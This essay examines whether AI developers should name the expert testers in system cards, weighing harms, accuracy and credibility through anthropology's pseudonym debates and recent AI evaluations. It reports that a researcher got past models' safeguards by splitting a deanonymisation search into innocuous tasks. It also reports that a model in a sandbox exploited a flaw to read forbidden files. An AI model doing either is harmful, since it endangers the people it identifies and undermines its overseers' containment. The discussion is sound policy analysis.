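How much the card would add to this danger depends on what is already public about the person. A chemist with twenty years of papers on nerve agents is easy to find, and a card would reveal only her link to the model. A government scientist who has never published would become findable for the first time. The risk may therefore be greatest for experts with little public record, whose names would also tell readers the least.

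Other harms come from what a person said. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, lists several that could affect 125 scientists who told Anthropic's AI interviewer how they use AI in their research. Anthropic published the transcripts in December 2025 with some details removed. Some scientists doubted their own technical skills, some criticised their collaborators, and some described uses of AI that might break an employer's or a journal's rules. Li argues that if readers recognised them, colleagues might question their papers or stop trusting them. Li infers these harms from the transcripts and calls the point about broken rules speculative. A tester's comments in a system card are usually less personal, but she could still face abuse if she judged a model safe and somebody later misused it.

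Being identifiable can cause trouble with an employer, as a mild case from anthropology shows. Julia Vorhölter, whose 2021 article on pseudonyms van der Geest was responding to, studies mental health care in Uganda. She once quoted a specialist at length under an invented name but named the NGO he worked for. The NGO's director of research recognised him and complained that she should have got the organisation's written consent. He worried that the specialist's opinions, for instance about other groups in the field, would reflect on the NGO. Vorhölter explained her methods and the exchange ended amicably. A virologist who tests models on the side could get a similar complaint from her university, especially if she had criticised a company that funds it.

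Some people have more to fear from a government. *Pseudonyms 2.0* (Nelson, 2015) describes fieldwork with a women's weaving cooperative in Guatemala. Its board worried that members of the military might retaliate if the women spoke publicly about the 1960–1996 civil war. The women talked freely about the war to visiting tourists but wanted to control who else heard. The closest equivalent among testers might be someone whose government would object to her helping a foreign company.

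Courts and regulators can demand names that nobody has published. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in the autumn of 2026. Bonta wanted more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, after a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The subpoena went to OpenAI rather than to a tester, but a developer's files are likely to include its testers' names and reports. Researchers have faced such demands too. In *How to write?*, Pauli (2021) introduces the case of Eva Riedke, an ethnographer who worked on the outskirts of Durban in South Africa and faced a demand for her material for the trial of a group of hitmen. A pseudonym in a published text gives little protection if a court can obtain the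 notes behind it.

### Retaliation by developers

A tester might also fear the developer. The evidence mostly concerns researchers who test models uninvited. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues explain that developers often claim in their documentation to support independent research, but don't make clear when red-teaming would break their usage policies. A researcher who guesses wrong could lose her account, which she may need for all her other work on the model. Longpre and colleagues think this risk may put many researchers off altogether. Some prefer Meta's Llama models because they can download the weights and have no account to lose.

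The group reports that legal uncertainty and technical barriers have affected it directly. It also notes that enforcement of usage policies is often lax, at least at OpenAI, so some researchers may be more afraid than they need to be. That was in 2024, and developers may have changed their practice since.

Longpre and colleagues propose two protections for independent research in the public interest. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would give legal protection to researchers who act in good faith and follow its policy for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical safe harbour, it would protect their accounts from moderation and suspension. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* contrasts people who look for security flaws in ordinary software, who can rely on voluntary promises from companies, established norms for disclosure and safeguards from the US Department of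 Justice, with researchers who test the safety of AI, who have nothing comparable. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour.

Leaving an invited tester's name out of a system card does not protect her from reprisal by the developer, which already knows who she is. She has the developer's permission to test, but if the company dislikes her findings, it can decline to hire her again without the public knowing she was ever involved. Publishing her name might even protect her slightly, because outsiders could notice that a critical tester was missing from the next card.

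Surveying the people named in OpenAI's old acknowledgements would provide better evidence on all these harms than comparisons with anthropology. They have been publicly linked to its models for up to three and a half years, and a researcher could ask whether strangers, employers or officials had ever bothered them because of it. The answers would give developers a rough rate of harm, although people who expected trouble may have asked OpenAI to leave them off.

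### Distress from the work itself

Red-teaming can also harm people in ways unrelated to being named. A worker who spends weeks coaxing a model into describing torture may find the work distressing whether or not her name appears in the card. She needs breaks, counselling, limits on how much of this material she sees, and the right to refuse a task.

Anthropic addresses this for crowd workers through wellness standards in its contracts with data-work platforms. The card doesn't include those standards, so readers can't tell what they require. Anonymity may even make it harder to check how well the standards work, because a journalist who wanted to ask workers about their conditions would first have to find them.

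### How well a missing name hides a person

In 2005 the anthropologist Cathy Small published *My Freshman Year*, about enrolling as an undergraduate at the university where she taught. She used the pseudonym Rebekah Nathan and called the university AnyU. Jacob Gershman, a reporter at the *New York Sun*, identified both before the book came out. As Nelson recounts, Small had mentioned that the university was near Las Vegas, was surrounded by mountains and had a school of hotel and restaurant management. Several universities matched each clue, but only Northern Arizona University matched them all. Small said afterwards that she had underestimated how much interest her hidden identity would create.

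Nelson found another failure in a dissertation that gave an organisation a pseudonym but listed its website, under its real name, in the bibliography. She tried to avoid this in her own work by paraphrasing online material, cutting words from quotations and leaving web sources out of her references. She even presented a few blog quotations as if they came from interviews. She calls this an unsatisfying compromise, since people write differently for an audience.

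Vorhölter doubts that pseudonyms can do what anthropologists expect of them. A quick web search is often enough to find the people and places in a study, and true anonymity requires so much abstraction that the writing may no longer help anyone discussing a real place. She also borrows Martin Tolich's distinction between external confidentiality, where outsiders cannot identify the people in a study, and internal confidentiality, where those people cannot identify one another. Internal confidentiality is much harder to achieve. William Foote Whyte used pseudonyms in *Street Corner Society*, his 1943 book about an Italian neighbourhood in Boston, but the people in it still recognised themselves and each other, and some felt betrayed.

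Disguise can work if it is thorough enough. In the 1970s van der Geest studied birth control and sexual relationships in a small town in Ghana, where people told him about abortions and accusations of witchcraft. He changed the names of the people and the town and published under a false name, Wolf Bleek. Twenty years later nobody had connected him with the town. But he had also kept his findings from the people he wrote about, so they could not respond. When he took copies of his thesis back to them, some were disappointed that their names were missing. A developer could hardly copy this method, because it has to publish its system card under its own name.

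### Language models as detectives

Gershman had to do his own detective work, but language models with web search have since made such work cheap, as three research teams showed in 2026. Li had one model pick out the scientists' interviews that mentioned published work. A second model then searched the web for matching publications and rated its confidence in each. Li checked the seven matches with the highest ratings by hand and accepted six. Some were theses, which identify the speaker directly because they have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Li got past the models' safeguards by splitting the search into tasks that looked harmless.

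Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to deanonymise the same interviews and also tested their method on people whose identities they could confirm. They took users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, summarised their posts, removed the direct identifiers and asked a model to work out who they were. When the model named someone, it was right 90% of the time, at a cost of 1 to 4 dollars per profile. These users had not been trying to hide, so they were probably easier to find than most. Even so, the result makes persistent handles look riskier, because a red-teamer who builds a reputation under one pseudonym leaves more clues with everything she posts.

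*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had released, most of them with people outside science. Wen and Li counted a match only if repeated runs kept producing the same person, but they could not confirm these matches. So they also wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people whose identities they knew because those people had identified themselves on Reddit.

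| Study | Texts | Correct identifications | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 interviews with scientists | 6 | By hand, against the publications |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 interviews with scientists | 9 | By hand |
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News profiles | 226 | Users' own links to LinkedIn |
| Wen and Li | 1,250 interviews | 43 | Agreement between repeated runs |
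| Wen and Li | 822 synthetic interviews | 47–48% for each of the five best set-ups | Known identities |

Wen and Li then tested several defences on 143 of the synthetic interviews whose subjects at least one model had already identified. Software that masks names and other standard identifiers made little difference. At least one of twelve attackers still identified the person in 85.3% of cases, because the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a role combined with a project and a period. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the attackers' average success rate from 75.1% to 34.2%. A developer could not do that in a system card without misinforming its readers.

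On average, the models confidently and correctly identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. Wen and Li think this is because a professor's institution, field and publications are all indexed online and together point to one person, while actors share their credits with large casts. Many expert testers have online records like those of professors.

These success rates do not apply directly to system cards. The people in the synthetic interviews gave eight answers of roughly a hundred words each, whereas Anthropic uses a single sentence to describe the chemist who scored its model at 0. A model trying to identify the chemist would have much less to search with. But an attacker can combine that sentence with other sources, such as an online CV that mentions testing for an AI company. New sources also keep appearing, and Li points out that some of the scientists will become easier to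 identify once the papers they described are published.

Li told Anthropic about the problem a day after the company released the interviews. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described its redactions as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet the script for one group of interviews included a promise that nothing participants shared would be personally attributed to them. A tester whose name is left off a card should find out whether the developer considers itself bound to withhold it or is doing so only as a courtesy.

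### A worked example: one of three chemists

The size of the anonymity set can be used to estimate how well omitting someone's name protects them. Suppose the chemist who gave the 0 is an outside expert in chemical defence, and a reader tries to identify her by adding one guess at a time. The numbers here are invented.

| What the reader adds | People who still fit |
|---|---|
| She is an expert in chemical defence | 6,000 |
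| She is free to work for a private company | 900 |
| She has spoken or written publicly about AI | 60 |
| Her online profile mentions testing AI models | 12 |

If the guesses are right, a reader who picks one of the twelve at random has a 1 in 12 chance of finding her, or about 8%. Her score is another clue. Suppose that she and two others on the list have said in public that chatbots are little use to chemists, and that each of these three sceptics is six times as likely as each of the other nine to have given the 0. The chance that a particular sceptic gave it is then 6 ÷ (3 × 6 + 9 × 1), or about 22%, compared with about 4% for each of the others.

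A colleague who knows who was on the panel has only three people to consider. If the chemist is the only sceptic among them, and so six times as likely as either of the others to have given the 0, the chance that she gave it is 6 ÷ (6 + 1 + 1), or 75%. Leaving out her name therefore protects her fairly well from strangers but poorly from her own profession. It is more useful to a chemist who fears threats than to one who fears for her next grant, although career fears are also a reason experts speak more frankly off the record.

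The stranger's best guess would also be wrong more than three times out of four, and someone else might then get the threats. If the chemist has no online profile, the last step removes her from the list and leaves twelve people who had nothing to do with her score. Language models make similar mistakes. Wen and Li looked at cases where a model's search found the right person but the model settled on a different answer. In 81.6% of those cases, the model named a specific wrong person.

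### Weighing the harm against the loss

Leaving a tester's name out of the card removes only part of her risk. The benefit is the reduction in her chance of being harmed, multiplied by how bad the harm would be. That benefit has to outweigh what is lost, including her credit and readers' chance to judge her expertise.

For a well-known expert, *p* and *q* may be close. If her chance of serious harassment were 2% with her name in the card and 1.5% without it (again, invented figures), anonymity would remove only a quarter of the risk. For the government scientist who has never published, *q* might be close to zero, so anonymity would remove nearly all of it. When the possible harm is an attempt to extract weapons knowledge from her, even a small reduction in risk could matter a lot. For someone who checks a model's grammar in Portuguese, there seems to be little harm to prevent.

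The best argument for caution is that a developer can add a name later but cannot withdraw one it has published. But a name can also be added too late. When van der Geest returned to Ghana after 23 years, many of the older people he had known were dead. For system cards, even a few months can be too long, since Anthropic published its next card about ten weeks after the September one. Naming a tester years later might please the tester but wouldn't help readers who had to decide at the time whether to trust the results.

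### Who should decide

McGranahan objects that arguments about protection can be paternalistic, and even colonial, because they assume that one answer suits everyone. She does not think that everyone who takes part in research is inherently vulnerable. Van der Geest similarly suggested in 2003 that hiding people's identities because of one's own ideas about privacy might be "ethical paternalism". The objection is, if anything, stronger for expert testers. A specialist in chemical defence probably knows more than an AI company about who might threaten her, and certainly knows more about her own employer, family and plans.

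One reply is McGranahan's own point that future risk is nearly impossible to judge. A tester who is happy to be named today might take a sensitive government job next year, or move to a country where her work would cause her trouble. The developer might also know things she doesn't, such as whether strangers have contacted other testers.

This is a good reason to be cautious, but a weak reason to let the developer decide. The developer can't predict her future either, and it can tell her what it knows. It also has its own interest in who is named, because a famous expert who praises a model is useful publicity and a named critic is harder to dismiss than an unnamed one.

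Researchers who don't ask participants whether they want to be named can guess wrong either way. Van der Geest assumed that people needed secrecy and disappointed some of them. In her doctoral thesis on young people in northern Uganda, Vorhölter used their real first names because she wanted to acknowledge them and felt fairly sure they would want it. A year after publishing the thesis, she attended a class at the local university, where a professor criticised her for not using pseudonyms and read out a passage that named a student in the room. Vorhölter still thinks her reasons were valid but regrets not asking the young people first.

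People in danger can decide for themselves what is published about them. The president of the Guatemalan cooperative told a volunteer about her experiences in the war, then said she did not want them on the internet. In Nelson's account, the two women discussed publishing the whole interview without her name or town, or only the parts about her childhood. The president chose to leave out the war. AI developers could offer testers a similar choice in system cards, because omitting a dangerous detail sometimes protects a person better than omitting her name.

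A tester's choice can affect other people, though. If two of the three chemists put their names to their scores, anyone who knows who was on the panel can work out the third chemist's scores. Her consent would therefore need to cover her colleagues' choices about being named, as well as the use of her own name.

### Whom the anonymity protects

Vorhölter notes that anthropologists have often criticised university ethics reviews for protecting the reputations of universities and funders more than the people in the research. An incident in Anthropic's September card raises the same suspicion about AI testing. An outside partner was evaluating Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate the model, but let it send code to a compiler outside the sandbox. In one of thousands of trials, the model used a flaw in this arrangement to retrieve files it should not have been able to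 read. In theory, the flaw could also have let it run any code.

The partner searched its records and found that the earlier Fable 5 had done the same thing in the same test. The partner called the incident a borderline case rather than a severe breach, and fixed the flaw. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity, partly because the model hid nothing and altered nothing outside the test.

Anthropic does not name the partner or explain why not. No individual seems to be at risk, and since the flaw is fixed, the name would be of little use to an attacker. Being named could embarrass the partner, and it might lose customers. But if the partner tests other companies' models in the same environment, those companies and their users would want to know whether those models had also read the files. Anthropic can't say what its Opus 5 model would have done, because the partner ran that test on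 it only after the fix.

In the same card, Anthropic does name Gray Swan, a testing firm that discovered it had mislabelled some of its results in earlier cards. A default setting had changed, so the models had been able to reason before answering in runs that Gray Swan marked as "without thinking". Anthropic explains the error and says that the new results use the correct settings. A security flaw is more embarrassing for a testing firm than a wrong label, which may be why Anthropic treated the two cases differently. It's also possible that the unnamed partner asked for anonymity and Gray Swan did not.

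The partner looked for earlier cases and told Anthropic about the one it found. It might have been less forthcoming if it had expected to be named beside the flaw, which is a reasonable defence of leaving its name out. Anonymity could encourage testing firms to report their own mistakes, but that would not justify withholding the name of an individual who had made no mistake and wanted credit.

The card covers two other findings only in aggregate. Anthropic had asked an earlier model, Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions, and published the resulting review. According to the review, Anthropic had internally grouped these two findings with the sandbox incident as resourceful but concerning behaviour. Anthropic responded that both came from external partners and that it would need a third party's approval to describe them. It considers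 neither as concerning as the sandbox incident.

Here the secrecy covers the findings as well as the people who made them. Readers cannot tell whether it protects a member of staff, a client, an unpatched flaw or somebody's reputation. Anthropic could have said what kind of interest the third party was protecting without naming that party.

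## The truth rationale: what an unnamed tester's judgement can support

McGranahan also thinks some sentences are better without a name because of what they claim, even when naming someone could do no harm. If she is right, a developer might leave its testers unnamed for accuracy as well as safety. Whether the accuracy reason holds depends on what the testers found.

### How leaving out a name can make a sentence more accurate

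Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An ethnographer learns what she knows from particular people.
2. Some of what they tell her is true only of them, but some of it could be true of anyone in their group.
3. When a sentence has a name on it, readers take it to be about the person named.
4. So if the ethnographer wants to describe the group, one man's name makes her claim look narrower than it is.

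Her clearest example is a line that several Tibetan veterans said: "This is the first time I've told my story." It is worth printing because so many of them had kept quiet, and attributing it to one named man would have hidden that.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. McGranahan has to know that the sentence holds beyond the man who said it, and her readers have to take her word for that. She accepts that nobody can check by repeating the work, because she thinks a second scholar studying the same people in the same way might not replicate the findings. Readers can see whether her account fits with other research. They can also look at the acknowledgements. She finds it ironic that ethnographers gain credibility there by thanking the people they disguise in the text.

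McGranahan's argument permits writers to leave names out but doesn't require them to. Naming one man would mislead readers, but writing "several veterans told me" would not, and it is more informative than "a veteran". McGranahan herself grants that scholars can make general claims with real names.

Withholding a name can also make readers doubt what the writer knows. One reader thought McGranahan did not know a mother's real name, although she had lived with that family on and off for five years. The book used the father's real name but not the mother's, and the reader couldn't tell whether McGranahan had withheld the name or never learned it. Other Tibetans checked the book in a similar way, looking at whose names were in it and how many there were. Readers of a system card likewise can't tell whether "a chemistry expert" has a distinguished record that the developer chose not to describe,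 or hardly any record.

### A pattern, an attack and an opinion

Red-teamers supply system cards with at least three kinds of claim, and the truth rationale suits only one of them well.

One kind is a pattern that many testers reported. In its September card, Anthropic compiles its red-teamers' complaints about Mythos 5.1. The model offered optimistic plans, told users that practical obstacles were no problem, and readily revised the plans when someone objected. Testers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten, and figures for yields and doses that were guesses. Experts and generalists both said that it rarely offered new ideas and kept proposing the same design however they prompted it.

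Like the veterans' sentence, these complaints describe how the model treats users in general, and attaching one biologist's name would make them look like problems only she had. A count of the testers who noticed each problem would help more than a name, but Anthropic doesn't give one. It does report, for another finding, that seven of the nine participants in the crop-disease exercise thought the task impossible without the model.

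The missing counts matter because Anthropic cites the complaints about weak new ideas and poor calibration among its reasons for judging that Mythos 5.1 falls short of "CB-2". That is the threshold at which a model could replace the rare specialists who are now the main barrier to developing new chemical or biological weapons.

Asking more experts can make up for not knowing who they are. Suppose that half the experts in a field answer a yes-or-no question about a model correctly 90% of the time, and the other half 60% of the time. A reader should give one unnamed expert a 75% chance of being right. A reader who knew her name might be able to tell which half she belongs to, and would then change that figure to 90% or 60%. But if nine unnamed experts are chosen at random and answer independently, the majority will be right about 95% of the time.

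If the developer happens to choose all nine from the weaker half, the figure drops to about 73%. To judge a reported pattern, readers therefore need to know how many testers reported it, how the developer found those testers, and whether they could all have made the same mistake. Most of Anthropic's testers used a version of the model without its usual refusals, and Anthropic thinks the problems may be worse in that version.

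The truth rationale for naming testers hardly applies to an attack that others can repeat. If a tester submits a prompt that gets past the safeguards, the developer can run it again to check that it works, whoever the tester is. Ethnographic findings are different because, on McGranahan's account, nobody can replicate them.

The public usually can't rerun the attack, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers, so readers have to rely on the developer's word. STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, addresses a similar problem. It allows a developer to leave out hazardous details if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that party's statement in its report. Under this arrangement, readers would need the independent party's name but not the tester's.

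A tester who reports that she could not get past the safeguards gives the developer nothing to rerun, so her report is more like an expert's opinion.

The truth rationale fails for opinions. When one expert judges that a model is no use to her, the second step of McGranahan's argument is missing, because nobody has shown that other experts would say the same. Two other experts said something very different from the chemist who gave Mythos 5.1 a 0. Calling her "a third" chemistry expert only removes information about where the claim came from, without correcting a claim that would otherwise look too narrow.

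### The chemist who gave a 0

On Anthropic's scale for how much a model helps, a 1 means help comparable to that of a junior specialist with a year or two of experience, and a 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The third chemist therefore rated the model below a junior specialist, while two of her colleagues rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist.

Readers can draw some conclusions from the role descriptions alone. None of the three chemists thought the model was world-leading, and Anthropic reports that no expert has yet scored any of its models that high. CB-2 is about replacing rare specialists, so all three ratings, including the 0, are evidence that the model falls short of it. The ratings also show that the chemists disagreed. For the biologists, the text gives only a median score of 2. If the other two chemists gave 3s, reporting only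 the chemists' median would have given a 3 and hidden the 0.

Readers can't tell from the role descriptions how much the model helps a chemist, because the 0 has too many possible explanations.

| Why she might have given a 0 | What would help readers check | Would her name help? |
|---|---|---|
| She knew so much that the model told her nothing new | Her qualifications and experience | Yes, if she has a public record |
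| Her scenario was harder than the others | An outline of each scenario | No |
| The model refused or held back | The number of refusals she met | No |
| She was not used to working with language models | Her experience and any training she had | Perhaps |
| She read the scale more strictly | Her written reasons | No |
| She had a stake in the result | Her employer, funding and ties to AI companies | Yes, if these are public |

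Some of these are real possibilities. Anthropic says the version without safeguards still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. It doesn't mention chemistry, and it doesn't think these problems affected its conclusions. Its own STEM Fellows found they needed their expertise to phrase questions in a way that got useful answers.

Knowing testers' credentials and conflicts of interest would help with about half of the table. Conflicts particularly matter because the developer often pays the tester. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessment organisations are small and risk depending on money from the companies they assess. A chemist paid by the day may be in a similar position. SecureBio says it discloses its funding, or the lack of it, in every public report and never accepts money that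 depends on the results. Developers could publish the same facts about individual experts without naming them.

Naming an expert lets readers check those disclosures. The developer chooses which of her credentials to list, but readers who know her name can look for what the developer left out, such as a grant from a rival company or an article dismissing chatbots as toys. They should look just as closely at the two chemists who were impressed.

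But even if Anthropic printed her full name and CV, the rows about the scenario, the refusals and the scale would stay unresolved. For those, readers need an account of the test and her reasons. STREAM, a set of 28 criteria that McCaslin and colleagues wrote after consulting 23 experts, includes several useful ones on disagreement. A report must at least state whether human graders largely agreed. For full credit, it must include a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two graders agree beyond chance. If there is too little data for a statistic, the developer should describe the disagreements in words.

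Developers following the standard also report notable disagreements about the final risk judgement and how they handled them. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample text, three of eight people on a safety team dissent. Three outside experts review the objections and split two to one, and the chief executive hears both sides. The sample contains no names, but readers still learn what each dissenter thought and what the company did about it.

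STREAM covers benchmarks, so Anthropic broke none of its rules in reporting on the chemists. Judged by STREAM's standard, though, Anthropic admitted the disagreement but didn't explain it, which would have been easier. A sentence on why the third chemist found the model so weak would have told readers more than her name. Outsiders can also apply STREAM, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) did in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* when they compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

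STREAM requires graders' affiliations but not their conflicts of interest, which it mentions only in sample text stating that the graders have none. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to provide enough information for readers to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. When a result is an expert's opinion, that information should include who pays the expert.

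### People who speak frankly only without their names

In the arguments so far, anonymity has been at best harmless to the truth. The anthropologist Miia Halme-Tuomisaari thinks it is sometimes the only way to get at the truth. She joined McGranahan's 2021 symposium expecting to conclude that anthropologists should give up pseudonyms, but changed her mind while writing her essay.

Halme-Tuomisaari studies officials at Finland's foreign ministry and people who work with the UN Human Rights Committee in Geneva. The committee's 18 independent experts monitor whether states comply with the international treaty on civil and political rights. States send the committee reports, and their delegates then answer questions at a hearing, where everyone expects them to speak for the state and not give their own opinions.

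The official version of these proceedings is on UN and government websites, and the officials will happily repeat it in interviews. Halme-Tuomisaari wanted to know what they said over lunch and coffee, when they talked about lobbying and shortages of money. One experienced insider told her that "everyone else has human rights except UN staff". People in such jobs could risk their careers by talking like this under their own names. If she had insisted on names, she would have heard the official version again, and her research would have been less true.

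She doesn't claim that pseudonyms hide people well. Colleagues in a government department of fifteen or fewer can probably guess who is speaking, but the speaker can still deny it. The sociologists Pugh and Mosseri (2023) make the same point in defence of pseudonyms in *Trust-building vs. “just trust me”*, arguing that even a person readers recognise has some protection as long as nobody can be certain.

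This argument for unnamed testers is better than McGranahan's because it covers individual opinions. A chemist who hopes for more work in the field might soften a harsh score published beside her name, so a developer might have to choose between an unnamed score of 0 and a named score of 2. A government scientist might not be free to give any opinion in public. Trials of signed peer review give some idea of how much people soften their views when they have to sign them.

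But the argument depends on who knows the names. Halme-Tuomisaari's officials confided in a scholar who did not employ them, whereas the chemist gives her score to the company whose model she is scoring. Leaving her name out of the card therefore lets her be frank with other readers, but not with her client.

Readers of a system card are also worse off than Halme-Tuomisaari's readers, who can compare an insider's complaint with the official version. They have only the developer's summary of the chemist's opinion, which is itself the official version. Anonymity would do more to bring out the truth if somebody independent held the names. For example, the evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI could interview testers in confidence and publish what they said.

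### Sixteen unnamed employees

A survey at Anthropic shows what can go wrong when the company holds the participants' names. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had already mastered most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

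METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the answers behind that sentence. Five of the 16 people had at first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR suggested it would be more accurate to say that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer directly.

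The mistake was small, and METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. But METR based that view partly on its own tests of the model, because it found the evidence in the Risk Report inadequate. The lowest answer on the survey form was "<50% chance", so even sixteen clear answers would have been compatible with any risk below 50%.

"None of the participants" is a claim about a pattern, the kind that needs names least. Anthropic still got the claim wrong, and printing sixteen names beside it would not have revealed the error. METR learned of the error because Anthropic answered its questions about the survey.

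The staff were also anonymous only to the public, since Anthropic knew whose answers implied more risk and could message them directly. METR points out that employees may feel more pressure to sound reassuring in a conversation than in a survey, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put heavy pressure on these five. METR saw only summaries of the conversations.

METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review in April 2026 and has published both. In the original, METR assesses the Risk Report as it received it and lists the miscounted answer as a significant issue. In the updated version, METR assumes that Anthropic will correct the error and reports no issues with how the company presented its evidence. That version mentions the miscounted answer only in a footnote and in an appendix, which explains what METR removed and why. METR recommends that readers use the original. METR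 (2026) had done much the same in March, when it reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

Anthropic had the right to redact the review and even to veto it, but it made no redactions. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if none had appeared. METR wants the company to have only the right to redact in future, not to veto.

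METR published the review in its own name without singling out any member of staff, which seems to be enough here. The review lists its objections with a reason for each, so readers can judge most of them without knowing which employee wrote them. Readers have to trust METR about the documents that only it saw, but METR's record is a better guide to whether they should than a researcher's name would be.

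### Answering what somebody has written about you

METR was able to correct Anthropic in public. In 2010, Shannon May argued in *Anthropology News* that the people anthropologists write about should be able to answer too, and that pseudonyms prevent this. Halme-Tuomisaari experienced a version of this problem after giving a network of Nordic human rights experts the false name SCANET in her doctoral thesis. Many of the scholars best placed to discuss her findings had taken part in the network's activities, but the pseudonyms prevented her from debating the findings openly with them, and her work had less influence as a result.

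May's example was a dispute over a *New Yorker* article in which the geographer Jared Diamond named people in Papua New Guinea who, he claimed, were involved in a tribal blood feud. They rejected his account and sued both him and the magazine. Anthropologists who knew the background criticised Diamond for sloppy research, among other things, and for not using pseudonyms. May thought they were wrong about the pseudonyms, because the people in the article could challenge Diamond as a result of being named. She called it "analytically timorous and ethically negligent" to write about people in a way that leaves them unable to respond.

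The same could happen to a tester. Suppose the third chemist told Anthropic that the model was useless for her scenario but might help with simpler ones, and the company shortened this to "a very weak assistant". If the card named her, she could publicly correct the summary. Because it doesn't, she would first have to reveal that she was on the panel, which her contract might forbid. The employee whose missing answer became a no was in a similar position, and METR had to correct the record.

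The Diamond case also supports the argument for pseudonyms. Diamond had publicly linked the people he named to a feud, so they had reason to respond, and a lawsuit is an expensive way to do that. If he had used pseudonyms, they might not have needed to sue.

People can also respond to what is written about them without being named, if the author goes back to them. Pugh and Mosseri discuss the sociologist Annette Lareau, who revisited the families in *Unequal Childhoods*, her study of how parenting helps pass class differences on to children. One mother felt the book made her family look like child abusers. Lareau reported the families' complaints in a later edition and kept their pseudonyms. This mother's family had been excited about the study at first, and Pugh and Mosseri suspect they might have chosen to use their real names, then greatly regretted it.

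A developer could do what Lareau did, but before publication. It could show each expert the sentence about her, print any objection and tell readers that it had done so. METR already signs off on the summaries of its work in Anthropic's cards. This procedure would protect the chemist from misquotation, which is most of what May wanted, but it would not help a reader who suspects the chemist is wrong and wants to ask her about it.

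### Would names make readers believe a card?

Some evaluators think names make judgements more trustworthy. Forum AI argues against anonymous raters in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*. The company assesses how AI models handle politics and breaking news, using experts who have spent decades building public reputations. It says these experts are harder to pressure or win over quietly because their "names are on the line."

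That is plausible, but the company has a commercial interest in saying so and offers no evidence that its experts judge better than unnamed ones would. The article doesn't name them either. Reputation can also distort judgement. An expert famous for warning about AI and biological weapons might find it awkward to give a new model a 0.

Pugh and Mosseri object more generally to the idea that names create trust. They reply to sociologists who want ethnographers to name people by default or have outsiders check their facts. In their view, these reformers wrongly assume that ethnographers ask readers for blind trust, a mistake they call the "trust me" fallacy. Names and fact-checks would not settle whether the interpretation is sound, which is what readers most need to judge.

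One of their examples comes from Pugh's own research on parents. Affluent parents told her they bought little for their children, but the children's bedrooms were well stocked. Poorer parents bought little and often claimed to buy a lot. Pugh's explanation is that both groups were distancing themselves from bad parents, affluent parents from the kind who couldn't say no and poorer parents from the kind who couldn't provide. A fact-checker with the parents' names might be able to confirm what they said, but readers would still have to decide whether the explanation was right. Pugh and Mosseri think fact-checkers can be more like a talisman, reassuring editors and funders who don't trust this kind of research.

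Naming the chemist would let readers confirm that she exists and look up her record, but it would not show that the model deserved a 0, that she had tried hard to get help from it or that Anthropic had reported her judgement fairly. A developer that wanted a flattering score could easily get one from a named expert by choosing somebody it expected to be impressed.

But Pugh and Mosseri can defend unnamed sources because an ethnography gives readers much else to judge by, including long scenes, quotations and signs that the author asked further questions when something puzzled her. Anthropic gives the third chemist's judgement only half a sentence, so her name would help readers more than a source's name would in a book. Readers would need her name less if Anthropic added a paragraph on what she asked the model to do, roughly what it answered and why she thought the answer was no better than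 a textbook.

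## What signed peer review and named auditors show

If the third chemist had expected her name to be published beside her score of 0, she might have scored Mythos 5.1 differently or declined to join the panel. Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of how being named affects AI testers.

A developer could run such a study by showing a group of experts the same transcripts, telling a random half that the system card would name them, and comparing the two halves' scores. But the study would need far more experts than most panels have. If scores on Anthropic's 0–4 scale had a standard deviation of one point, it would need about 64 experts in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of half a point. OpenAI surveyed only 14 experts for its danger thresholds, so several developers would probably have to pool their panels.

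Two other fields have tested naming. Medical journals have randomly assigned reviewers to sign their reviews, and Britain and the United States have made accounting firms reveal who led each audit.

### Reviewers who sign

Before publishing a paper, a journal usually asks other experts to comment on it and recommend whether to accept it. Traditionally, the journal does not tell the authors who the reviewers were.

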